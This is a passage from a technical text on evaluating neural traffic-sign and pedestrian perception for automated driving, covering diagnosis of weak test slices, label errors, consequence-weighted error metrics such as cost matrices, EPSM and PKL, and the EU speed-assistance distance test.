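The developer first counts the training examples in the slice, which requires condition labels on the training images too. The developer can then check three distributions from Moustafa and colleagues' formulas. p(o) is the share of images with condition o, such as dirt, p(y|o) is the share of each sign type y within that condition, and p(x|y,o) describes how the images x of one sign type vary under that condition. A training set could have 3,000 images of dirty signs but only 30 of a dirty "60" sign, all showing the same sign beside the same road. The total would look adequate, and the developer would find the gap only in the more detailed counts.

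*The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with pedestrians. A network can score well on the class "person" and still struggle with people who are stooping, if few of them appear in the data.

A low count of training examples suggests, but does not prove, that too little data caused the errors. If the recogniser reads signs at twilight well after training on equally few examples, scarcity alone does not explain its trouble with dirt. If the count is zero, the developer should check whether the ODD includes the sign or condition. If it does, the data collection left it out, and if it doesn't, somebody has to decide whether it should.

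### Checking labels and readability

The network learns wrong answers from mislabelled training data, and wrong labels in the test data can create a weak slice or hide one. Suppose that annotators labelled 100 signs in fog and overlooked another 20. The recogniser misses 10 of the labelled signs and 15 of the unlabelled ones. The test gives a miss rate of 10%, but the true rate is 25 out of 120, or 21%. The recogniser also found five of the unlabelled signs, and the test counts these as false positives.

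Missing labels are common. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of manually re-annotating four widely used image datasets. In the street-scene datasets Cityscapes and KITTI, the original labels had left out 11% and 42% of visible objects respectively, though the KITTI figure includes areas that its creators deliberately left unlabelled. Many of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. Among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high, the missing labels amounted to only 2% to 4% of the original number of labels in these two datasets. This suggests that traffic-sign labels are least reliable for distant signs.

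Wrong classes were much rarer than missing boxes in all four collections. This is less reassuring for speed limit signs, because a dirty "60" is easier to confuse with a dirty "80" than a car is with a pedestrian.

Software can search for label errors by comparing a detector's output with the labels, but *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that even the best such methods missed up to 66% of the real label errors for pedestrians in KITTI. A weak slice is usually small enough to check by hand. In that study, collecting eleven answers on whether a box contained a pedestrian took about 38 seconds in total, so 500 boxes would take a little over five hours of work. Finding unlabelled signs takes longer because someone has to search the whole image.

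The annotators should not see the old label, because people tend to confirm a suggested class. Penquitt and colleagues observed this in some of their four datasets but hardly at all in KITTI. Careless relabelling can also add more errors than it removes, as the pedestrian study showed. If the same mistake recurs, the annotation instructions probably need changing. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists a missing feedback loop of this kind among the causes of persistent labelling errors.

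The same people can test whether the image contains the information. They look at the sign without its label and can answer "can't tell", an option that both re-annotation studies offered. If most of them can't read the sign, more training images are unlikely to help. They should look at the image at the resolution the network receives. If they can read the sign only in the original image, the system is losing the information when it shrinks the image, and a higher input resolution may solve the problem. They should also look at later frames, since a sign that is illegible at 60 metres may be clear at 30.

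Human readability is only a rough guide. In the German benchmark, the best network made fewer errors than the best person, so a network may be able to read some images that people cannot.

### Locating the failing stage

If people can read the signs, the developer must then find the stage that fails. The most direct way is to give the classifier the annotators' boxes instead of the detector's. If the classifier then classifies the signs correctly, the detector caused the errors.

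Testing the classifier only on signs that the detector found can overstate its accuracy, because the detector tends to find the easier signs. Suppose a test contains 1,000 signs on dark roads. The detector finds 700, and the classifier reads 665 of those correctly, or 95%. Given the annotators' boxes for all 1,000 signs, the classifier reads 880 correctly, or 88%. The detector is still the bigger problem here, but the classifier also needs work.

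*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) divides most common detectors into four successive steps and shows that a failure in any of them can cause a miss. It is easy to check whether the detector produced a box with a confidence just below the cut-off. If it did, a lower cut-off would recover the sign, but would usually also produce more false reports.

A model's errors on its training images help separate model gaps from data gaps. If a network misclassifies dirty signs it was trained on, the developer should check its size, input resolution and training settings. If it classifies those signs correctly but fails on new ones, the training examples are probably too few or too similar.

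### Adding data and retesting

The developer can confirm a data gap only by experiment. The developer collects new examples of dirty signs, adds some to the training set and keeps the rest for testing. Each physical sign and each drive may appear in only one of the two groups. If the miss rate on the held-out signs falls after retraining, the old data were insufficient.

Training is partly random, so miss rates shift a little whenever a developer retrains, even on the same data. The developer should also retrain a few times without the new images and compare the results.

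The developer can also estimate the benefit before collecting more data by training the network with a quarter, half and all of the existing examples of dirty signs. If the miss rate still falls noticeably between half and all, more examples will probably help. If it has levelled off, they probably won't, unless the new examples are more varied.

| Result | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
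| No training examples, and the ODD does not mention the sign or condition | specification | decide whether the ODD should include it |
| Few or very similar examples, and errors mainly on new signs | data | collect more varied examples |
| Many wrong or missing labels in the slice | labels | correct them and measure the slice again |
| Most people cannot read the sign | image | improve the camera or resolution, add a sensor, or restrict the ODD |
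| Errors even on readable, correctly labelled training images | model | change the network or its training |
| Errors disappear with the annotators' boxes | detector | repeat the checks for the detector alone |

The errors in a slice can have several causes. Dirty signs, for example, may be both rare in the training data and partly illegible. Sorting a sample of 50 errors by cause gives a rough idea of how much each remedy could help.

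### Signs on dark roads and signs outside the list

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, provide test results that show two of these causes side by side. They built a traffic-sign system for a small, cheap computer that fits on a dashboard. A detector searches every third frame for signs of any kind, a tracker follows them, and a separate classifier assigns each one to one of 41 classes. They tested it on four videos from Indian roads with 50,732 frames in total:

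| Video | Detection score (mAP) | Precision | Recall | Signs labelled correctly | Average sign area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city streets at night | 73.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 13,232 |
| Rain | 61.2% | 54.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 13,199 |
| Rural roads without street lights | 56.6% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% | 4,684 |
| Unusual and unlisted signs | 59.4% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 37.1% | 5,499 |

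(Precision and recall are averages over the sign classes.)

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the detector was the bottleneck on the dark rural roads. The precision and recall figures support this. Misread signs lower both precision and recall, while signs that the detector overlooks lower only recall. Recall was 14 percentage points lower on the rural roads than in the city, and precision was only 7 points lower, so the detector probably overlooked many of the missing signs. Mishra and colleagues recommend improving the detector, for example with networks adapted to low light or by combining several exposures of the same scene.

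But the results do not show that darkness was the cause. On average, signs in the rural video cover about a third as many pixels as those in the city, and small signs are hard to detect in any light. Comparing rural and city signs of the same size would help separate the two effects. If small size is the problem, a higher input resolution may help more than more training images of dark roads.

The rural video also contains few signs. It has 1,127 labelled instances, but each sign appears in many frames. If signs stay in view for two to three seconds at 30 frames per second, these instances come from fewer than 20 signs.

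The researchers had selected the training dataset's images from the city, rain and rural videos, which is another reason for caution. The networks have therefore probably trained on some of the same signs, and they may do worse on other dark roads. Abrecht and colleagues list this kind of leakage among their safety concerns. The researchers had also discarded images with severe glare or motion blur. Three other recognition models had detection scores of 90% to 94% on the selected images but only about 60% to 70% on the city video. The discarded images may explain part of that drop. If so, the training data have a gap that the image test could not reveal.

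In the video with unusual signs, the classifier was the weaker stage. The detection score was slightly higher than on the dark roads, but the system labelled only 37% of the signs correctly. Mishra and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some signs belong to one of the 41 classes but have an unfamiliar shape, material or lettering. This is a data gap, and more varied training images should help. Other signs belong to none of the 41 classes, so the classifier cannot name them correctly, even with more data for the existing classes.

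The best available classification for such a sign is "unknown". The system classified one large direction board this way, but it classified a decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence. It keeps a label once three of the last five readings match and their average confidence is above 60%, so it could have carried this error through all the following frames.

The published scores do not separate the two kinds of error, which need different remedies. If 40% of the signs belonged to missing classes, even a perfect classifier for the 41 classes would label at most 60% correctly, unless the scoring accepts "unknown" as correct. Before collecting more images, the developer should therefore separate errors on sign types that are on the list from errors on those that are not.

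Missing sign types call for a change to the specification. It has to state which types the function must read and what it should do with all others. The developer cannot simply copy a complete list, because *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), which presents a worldwide collection of signs, found no globally valid classification of them. Adding a type to the list creates a need for training and test images of it. For the types that remain off the list, the developer has to test how often the system answers "unknown". (A later section covers methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation.)

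Some errors came from the system's tracker, filtering rules and search rate rather than its detector or classifier, so more training data would not fix them. When Mishra and colleagues added their tracker and filtering rules to another recognition model, its detection score fell from 70% to 56%. One rule, which relabels small advertisements as "unknown", affected 13% of that model's boxes, and the tracker dropped another 7%. On a test drive that reached 71 km/h, the system also had trouble settling on a label for some briefly visible signs because it searched for signs only about five times a second.

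### Remedies and the tests they require

New training data extend the model's coverage of the ODD, but retraining changes the whole network, including its behaviour in conditions where it already worked. Abrecht and colleagues warn that extra data for under-represented cases may affect performance on others. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests for every condition in the ODD.

The most sensitive way to find such side effects is to compare the old and new models sign by sign. Suppose the old model missed 20 of 500 clean signs and the new one misses 30. From the totals alone, the developer would calculate that a difference this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But if the new model misses 12 signs the old one read, and reads only 2 the old one missed, an imbalance this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

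Moustafa and colleagues propose filling data gaps with synthetic images. In their cycle, the developer generates test images for a condition such as fog, finds the gaps, generates training images to fill them, retrains the model and revises the requirements. If the same software produces both the training and the test images, the model may improve only on fog simulated by that software. At least the final test should therefore use real images.

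Restricting the ODD leaves the model unchanged, so the results for the remaining conditions stay valid. The developer still has to recalculate any overall miss rate, because the mix of conditions changes, and test whether the function switches off where it should. This remedy works for fog or heavy rain, which the car can detect from the whole image, but not for dirty signs, because a recogniser that misses a sign cannot detect dirt on it.

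If the camera image lacks the information, another sensor may supply it. Mishra and colleagues suggest infrared, radar or depth sensors, though these make the system more complex and increase its power use. A sensor that finds a sign in the dark may still be unable to read the number on it, so the developer has to test detection and reading separately. The combined system can also perform poorly in different conditions from the camera alone, as the Qualcomm system's results at night suggest, so the developer has to search for weak slices again.

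Changes to the specification have the widest consequences. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car that cannot predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians because its specification does not mention hidden areas. Once the developer adds them, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a matching data requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. If the developer adds electronic signs to the speed-limit ODD, the training set likewise needs labelled examples of them, and the coverage of the test set falls, as it did when fog was added.

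Such changes can also come from sources other than errors. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), ISO 21448 also suggests analysing the requirements, the ODD and field experience. Hodge and colleagues likewise have developers return to an earlier stage when a model fails verification, to gather more data or redefine the requirements.

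Each round of diagnosis also uses up test data, because a developer who has studied the errors in a test set and changed the system in response can no longer treat that set as independent. The set remains useful for comparing model versions, but the safety case needs results from a second set that has enough signs for each condition and that nobody uses until the system is final.

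## Weighting errors by their consequences

A miss rate weights every error equally, but errors differ greatly in the harm they can do. Reading a 60 speed limit sign as 120 can cause a crash, while reading a 120 sign as 100 usually delays the driver slightly. Consequence-weighted metrics weight each error by the harm it could cause. Developers have to decide what counts as an error before they can assign these weights.

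### Deciding what counts as an error

Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, lists the decisions behind any count of true positives, false positives and misses. The checklist deals with road users, but most of it carries over to a speed-limit sign:

| Point in the checklist | Question for a speed-limit sign |
|---|---|
| Range | From what distance must the recogniser report the sign? |
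| Occlusion | Does a sign count if a lorry hides half of it? |
| Labelling | What do annotators do with a sign they can't read? |
| Relevance | Do signs for an exit lane or a parallel road count? |
| Matching | If the same limit stands on both sides of the road, does one report cover both signs? |
| Timing | How late may the report come, and is a single missed frame an error? |
| Wrong class | Is an 80 reported for a 60 a detection with the wrong number, or a miss plus a false report? |

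The rule for counting misses can change the miss rate several times over. Suppose annotators mark 200 signs in a recording and the recogniser reports the correct limit for 160. The car turned off long before reaching 10 of the other 40, lorries partly hid 8, and 6 applied only to an exit lane. The recogniser reported 4 after the car had passed them, misread 5 and never reported 7. Under a strict rule, all 40 are misses, which gives a miss rate of 20%. A lenient rule excludes the 24 signs that were partly hidden, never reached or only for the exit lane, and counts late reports and misread signs as detections. That leaves 7 misses among 176 signs, or 4%.

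Hoss warns that leaving out "irrelevant" objects requires care. A test may exclude a pedestrian who is far from the road but running towards the intersection. Similarly, the speed limit for the exit lane becomes relevant as soon as the car takes the exit.

Test results can also leave out processing delay, because many tests timestamp each model output with the moment the camera took the image. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres during a half-second delay.

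These rules are easy to leave out of a publication. When Hoss applied the checklist to one of his own earlier tests, he found several that the original paper had not mentioned. One was that the test had considered objects only while they were in full view.

Even a carefully defined count does not measure harm. Hoss notes that a miss can be safe if the object is far enough away, and that a true positive can be unsafe if the system gets the object's speed wrong. A correctly read speed limit for an exit lane can also be an unsafe true positive.

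### A cost matrix for speed limits

The simplest consequence-weighted metric for signs is a cost matrix, a table that assigns a cost to every possible confusion. Here is one for three speed limits and a car that adopts whatever limit it reads:

| Sign shows | Read as 60 | Read as 80 | Read as 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A limit read too high costs 10 and a limit read too low costs 1. (These weights are illustrative.) If C_ij is the cost of reading sign i as sign j, and N_ij is how often that happens in the test, the total cost is

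$$\text{cost}=\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,N_{ij}$$

Suppose two recognisers each read 1,000 signs and make 20 errors:

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Limits read too low | 18 | 2 |
| Limits read too high | 2 | 18 |
| Cost | 18 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 38 | 2 × 1 + 18 × 10 = 182 |

These recognisers have the same accuracy, but B's weighted error is almost five times as high. B does worse for any weight above 1 on high readings, so the ranking does not depend on the exact weight.

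Other rankings depend on the weight given to a high reading. A third recogniser that reads 60 limits too low and none too high has a weighted error total of 60, which is worse than A's. If a high reading has a weight above 21 instead of 10, the third recogniser is better than A.

The matrix can also cover missed signs. If the car keeps the previous limit until it reads a new one, missing a sign has the same effect as misreading it as the previous one. Missing an 80 after a 120 therefore gets a weight of 10 and missing a 120 after an 80 gets a weight of 1, whereas a simple miss rate counts both equally.

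Each function needs its own matrix. If the car only shows the speed limit on the dashboard, all the weights are lower. The developer may also want separate matrices for dry and wet roads, because driving at 120 instead of 80 is more dangerous in rain.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) weights confusions between classes with plus signs instead of numbers. Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets four, mistaking a vehicle for background gets three, and mistaking background for a pedestrian gets one. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) builds a cost matrix for traffic signs from estimated fines and vehicle damage, and calls the values "user-specific".

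*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) questions whether fine grading is necessary. It builds a hierarchy of the categories a car must distinguish and looks for confusions between legal categories in which the wrong answer is the more cautious one. It finds only two acceptable cases. Most other confusions lead directly to a breach of traffic rules, so the paper treats them all as critical. That is a reasonable default for signs with different meanings, but for speed limits it would discard the difference between A and B.

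### A safety score for three voting networks

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) applies a severity matrix to all 43 sign types in the German benchmark. In an N-version system, several separately trained networks classify the same sign and then vote.

They start with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering worksheet that lists how a system can fail, why, and with what effect. Their worksheet has eight entries:

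- the system assigns the wrong sign type
- it produces no output
- it responds too slowly
- the hardware fails
- an attacker breaks into the system
- someone has manipulated the image to deceive the network
- the camera delivers no image
- the system wakes up too late

The severity matrix covers only the first kind of error, so overlooked signs do not affect the score. They could not show up in the benchmark anyway, because each of its images contains a sign.

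An FMEA usually multiplies a failure's probability, its severity and the chance that nobody notices it in time. Gao and colleagues drop the third factor because the system works in real time. They rate each confusion as harmless, minor or severe, with scores of 0, 1 and 10. With S_ij for that score and P_ij for the share of all test images that show sign i and that the network reads as sign j, they calculate

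$$\text{risk}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S_{ij}\,P_{ij},\qquad \text{safety score}=\frac{1}{1+\text{risk}}$$

For example, the best of their three networks, EfficientNetB0, made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on 6,315 images. Its risk is (17 × 10 + 27 × 1) / 6,315, or 0.031, and its safety score is 97.0%.

In soft voting, each network gives a probability for every sign type, and the system picks the type with the highest sum. Gao and colleagues first multiply each network's probabilities by a weight that is inversely proportional to its risk. They used half of the benchmark's test images to set the weights and the other half to compare the systems:

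| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 91.26% |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 96.02% |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 96.98% |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 97.12% |
| Soft voting, weights from risk | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% |
| Soft voting, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.35% |

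The last two rows compare weights chosen by a language model with weights derived from risk. The language model, given the same test results and severity matrix, chose weights that led to the highest accuracy. The risk-derived weights led to slightly more errors in total but fewer severe and minor ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the language model's weights.

The evidence for the voting method itself is thin. The method made six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 alone, but each physical sign contributes about 15 images to half of the test set, so a single sign could account for all six. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a new random split, the severe error counts were 14 and 16.

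They also tried a weighted vote on each network's single best answer. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than the other two networks combined, so the result of the vote should always match its answer. In the second split, the vote and EfficientNetB0 alone had identical results.

The gain was larger on images that the researchers had manipulated to deceive the networks. In one such test, EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors, while soft voting with risk-based weights made 48. The voting system misclassified 38% of these images but had a safety score of 78%. The safety score is harder to interpret than the number of severe errors, because even a system that made a severe error on every image would score 9%.

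The severity matrix rates reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 and reading a 120 limit as 60 as equally severe. A developer could defend this, since a car that suddenly slows to 60 km/h on a motorway may be hit from behind. But the matrix also rates two other errors as harmless: reading a stop sign as a general danger sign, and reading a "go right" sign as a 120 limit. With 43 sign types there are 1,806 possible confusions, and someone has to justify the rating for each.

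### Relevant zones and distances

The harm from an error in perceiving pedestrians or vehicles depends mainly on where they are and how fast everyone is moving. The most basic metrics use only distance.

Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, count missed pedestrians in three zones ahead of the car. At the University of Wuppertal, they derived the zones from the braking distance at up to 50 km/h. The smallest reaches 12.5 metres, the distance for emergency braking. The next reaches 25 metres, for normal braking, and the largest twice as far. They tested a network that classifies every pixel, using 50 synthetic street scenes:

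| Zone | Pedestrians | Completely missed | Overlap of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12.5 m | 32 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |
| Up to 25 m | 95 | 1 (1%) | 12 (13%) |
| Up to 50 m | 305 | 15 (5%) | 125 (41%) |
| Whole image | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |

The overlap is a version of IoU calculated on pixels. Most missed pedestrians were outside all three zones, so the miss rate falls from 27% to 5% if only pedestrians in the largest zone are counted. The required overlap matters just as much, since the rate in the same zone rises to 41% if the network has to cover more than half of a pedestrian.

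One miss among 32 pedestrians is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 16%. Brüggemann and colleagues, who call the zones placeholders, ignore where the car and the pedestrians are heading for simplicity, and assume a dry road. In rain the zones would have to be longer, so some misses classed as irrelevant in the table would count.

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, turn the question around and ask up to what distance the network misses nobody. For each distance d, they take the worst overlap (IoU) of any pedestrian p up to that distance. The metric is the greatest distance at which this worst value still reaches a threshold δ:

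$$\text{IoU}_{\text{dist}}(d)=\min_{p:\ \text{dist}(p)\le d}\text{IoU}(p),\qquad \text{dIoU}_\delta=\max\{d:\ \text{IoU}_{\text{dist}}(d)\ge\delta\}$$

In a simulated test with 1,196 pedestrians, the result was 54 metres for a threshold of 0.15 and 33 metres for 0.5.

The metric is in metres, so a developer can compare it with a stopping distance. The formula in Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign simulation gives a car at 48 km/h a stopping distance of about 26 metres on a dry road and 51 metres on a wet one. At the stricter threshold, the network would recognise pedestrians early enough only on the dry road. The test images all show daytime scenes in the same weather, so they cannot support a claim about rain at either threshold.

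Because the metric uses the worst case, many pedestrians who are easy to detect cannot offset one who is hard to detect. Additional test images can shorten the distance but never lengthen it, so two results are comparable only if they come from the same test set. A single labelling error can also determine the result. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an apparent failure at about 52 metres to a box that their software had drawn around two different pedestrians.

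### Adding speed and the severity of a collision

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) adds the consequences of a possible collision to the evaluation. The metric predicts how the car and each object will move for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. An undetected object counts as safety-critical if it is predicted to come closer than a safe distance during that time. The safe distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for careful driving.

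The metric then estimates the speed of the impact and assigns a factor. A collision with almost no effect gets 0.9, a risk of minor injuries 0.75, a risk of serious injuries 0.5, and a high probability of death 0. For detection without tracking, the score is roughly

$$S=f_c\,f_t\,\frac{A+Q}{2},\qquad A=1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{false reports}}{\text{objects}}$$

Q is the average overlap of the correctly detected boxes, f_c is the factor for the worst possible collision in the image, and f_t lowers the score if detection takes too long.

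In one example, a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false reports, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit at a deadly speed. That miss makes the factor 0, so the score is also 0, regardless of how well the detector handled everything else.

On real street recordings from the KITTI dataset, two older detectors, Faster-RCNN and RRC, both had a recall of 73%, but Faster-RCNN had a safety score of 0.46 and RRC had 0.69. Volk and colleagues conclude that Faster-RCNN missed relevant objects or located them badly. False detections probably explain part of the gap, because they made up 42% of Faster-RCNN's detections and 14% of RRC's.

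The metric can also be surprisingly high when recall is low. In a simulated rural scene, RRC had a recall of only 14% but scored 0.79, because one of the two objects was too far away to matter. At that recall, the formula above gives at most 0.57, so the calculation apparently leaves irrelevant objects out of A as well. A safety engineer would want to check the scene before accepting such a score.

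Members of the same group at the University of Tübingen later simplified the metric and added lane detection. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 for each object. The first is criticality C, which depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3\,(\text{TTC}-2.5)}}$$

A collision one second away gets a value of 0.99, one 2.5 seconds away gets 0.5, and one four seconds away gets 0.01. Similar formulas cover near misses and traffic from behind, and the highest value is used. A pedestrian gets the full value of 1 within a circle of about five or six metres. The size of the circle depends on the pedestrian's speed but not on the car's. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a newer metric that focuses on how unpredictably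 pedestrians and cyclists move.

The second number is severity I, which comes from statistical models of real accidents. For a pedestrian of age A hit at speed V, the probability of a serious injury is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.9893\,+\,0.0013\,V^2\,+\,0.0286\,A)}}$$

With V in km/h, a 40-year-old has an 80% probability of serious injury at 50 km/h and a 34% probability at 30 km/h. EPSM converts these into severities of 0.64 and 0.27. It treats any probability below 50% as no expected harm to the person, which is hard to defend when about one collision in three at 30 km/h causes a serious injury.

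The object score gives extra weight to the worst two cases:

$$S_{obj}=1-\frac{16\,w_0+4\,w_1+\sum_{i\ge2} w_i}{16\,c_0+4\,c_1+\sum_{i\ge2} c_i}$$

Here c is an object's criticality, and w is criticality times severity for a missed object. For a detected object, w must be zero, because otherwise a perfect detector could not score 1. Suppose a scene has ten objects and the detector misses one, a crossing car with a criticality of 0.9 and a severity of 0.8. The other nine each have a criticality of 0.2. Recall is 90%, but the score is 0.31. Without the factors 16 and 4, the score would be 0.73.

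EPSM combines the object score with a lane score so that the lower score counts more. If the object score is 0.2 and the lane score is perfect, the combined score is 0.30, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. EPSM then applies a penalty if a missed object is in a lane that the system has located wrongly, because the two errors together can cause the car to steer into the object.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this on 4,995 images from 159 simulated accidents in the DeepAccident dataset. In one accident, a car approaches an intersection and fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left. The object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 images, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

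Across all images, average recall was 95%, while the average combined safety score was 0.55. Every scenario ends in a collision, so the average safety score does not describe normal driving. The detections also came from a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector. The experiment shows that the metric responds to dangerous misses, but not how well it predicts accidents. Gamerdinger and colleagues suggest extending the metric to traffic signs in the future.

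### Two metrics, two rankings

Consequence-weighted metrics should broadly agree if they measure the same underlying safety. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared two of them on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings.

The Object Criticality Model rates each object by its distance, its time to collision and whether its path crosses the car's. It then uses these ratings as weights in calculating precision and recall, which Rønnestad and colleagues combined into a weighted F1 score. Planning KL divergence (PKL) instead runs a route planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how much the car's planned positions differ, with zero meaning no difference.

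In one scene, the car turns right while two other cars pass in front of it. Rønnestad and colleagues scored two lidar detectors, PointPillars and SSN, and then altered the detections:

| Detections | Weighted F1, PointPillars | Weighted F1, SSN | PKL, PointPillars | PKL, SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| One false car added nearby | 0.63 | 0.85 | 20.7 | 5.2 |
| Nearest car removed | 0.56 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

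In the unaltered scene, SSN scores better than PointPillars on weighted F1, because PointPillars reported two nonexistent cars just in front of the vehicle. PointPillars scores better on PKL, because the path planned from its detections hardly changed. Removing the nearest car from SSN's detections even improved its PKL slightly, although a safety metric should penalize this kind of miss.

Over 894 scenes, the correlation between PKL and weighted F1 was only 0.21, or 0.32 by rank. It rose to about 0.6 when the researchers removed nearby cars from the detections and kept only scenes with at most four cars. PKL was more sensitive to false detections of cars, while weighted F1 was more sensitive to missed cars. Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that developers should use both metrics. The study did not compare either metric with actual collisions, so it does not show which is right when they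 disagree.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the weights are judgements. Volk and colleagues got their factors of 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps, and the accident record doesn't require those values. Their verbal labels are judgements too. The 2020 metric labels a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while EPSM, five years later, labels the same range "bad". The average score on the accident data, 0.55, falls in this range.

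Supporters of weighting can reply that an ordinary miss rate also involves a judgement, because it treats all misses as equally bad. With a published cost matrix, reviewers can at least dispute individual entries. Some weights also have an empirical basis, like EPSM's injury models. Developers can recalculate the score over a range of plausible weights, and if the ranking stays the same, as it does for recognisers A and B, the exact weights don't matter much. Developers should also fix the weights before they see the test results, so that they can't choose weights that favour their own system.

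A single score also lets good results in some conditions offset bad results in others, just as an average miss rate does. Suppose a recogniser has a weighted error of 20 per 1,000 signs in clear weather and 500 in fog, and 5% of signs are in fog. Its average weighted error is 44. A second recogniser with a weighted error of 50 in all weather looks worse on average, although its weighted error in fog is a tenth of the first one's.

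The metrics from Tübingen prevent an average from hiding a serious error within one image, but not across many images. Within an image, they use the worst case or give it more weight. On the accident data, EPSM's average object score was 0.70 and its lowest was 0.02. Calculating the score separately for each condition in the ODD and reporting the worst images alongside the average would remedy this.

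The hardest problem is that an object's relevance depends on what the vehicle will do next. Fixed zones ignore this. Volk and colleagues take a cautious approach and count, for instance, cars that should stop at a red light, in case one of them doesn't. PKL takes the vehicle's plans into account directly, so its score can change when the developer updates the planner, even if the detector stays the same. Lyssenko and colleagues object that such a metric can only evaluate a complete vehicle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that PKL gives no physical quantity for a single error. In one of the paper's examples, a tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. An engineer can assess that distance and duration directly.

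It is also unclear whether the more elaborate metrics predict driving performance any better. Hoss cites a 2023 study by Schreier and others in which metrics that used ordinary error counts and no planner still predicted it best.

The best way to check a metric is to test it against collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) validates its metric against the collision rate in simulations where the car acts on its own detections. The metric uses simple geometric rules, such as whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and needs no access to the planner. Collision rates are stronger evidence than a few convincing scenes, but they depend on how realistic the simulator and its driving software are.

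Volk et al. and Gamerdinger et al. both present their metrics as evaluations of perception alone. Neither group claims that a high score guarantees a safe vehicle.

For a speed-limit recogniser, a developer can avoid most of these problems by setting a separate maximum error rate for each kind of error in each condition. On rainy nights, for example, the maximum could be lower for readings that are too high than for readings that are too low. The developer still has to judge which errors are severe, but many harmless successes can no longer make up for a few dangerous failures. Each maximum can also come from a hazard analysis, like the permitted miss rate in the runway example.

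Setting a separate limit for each type of error requires larger tests, because severe errors are rare. Recogniser A read the limit too high on 2 of 1,000 signs. If the signs were independent, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.63%, three times the measured rate. A weighted score has the same uncertainty but doesn't show it. Three more high readings would raise A's score from 38 to 68.

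## Measuring traffic-sign recognition on public roads and test tracks

European law limits errors in one sign-recognition function, the speed-limit display that every new car must have. The law measures the distance a car drives while showing the correct speed limit. A Croatian track test of 17 cars counted the signs each car showed correctly, and Qualcomm counted the signs its system detected. These three measures can give very different percentages for the same car on the same road.

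### The EU's distance metric

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the driver the current speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it, either with a warning or by limiting the speed. The driver can override it or switch it off. All new cars sold in the EU have needed it since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) describes the tests that a system must pass for official approval. Its main metric is the "true positive distance":

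$$TP_D=\frac{d_{correct}}{d_{total}}\times 100\%$$

Here d_total is the distance driven under a speed limit that counts for the test, and d_correct is the part of it on which the car has the right limit. The score must be at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three road types: urban, non-urban, and motorways or similar.

The test drive covers 400 km of public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance on each road type and at least 15% in the dark. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has become stable. On a 400 km drive with 100 km of urban roads, a car that only just reaches 80% on the urban roads needs at least 93.3% on the rest.

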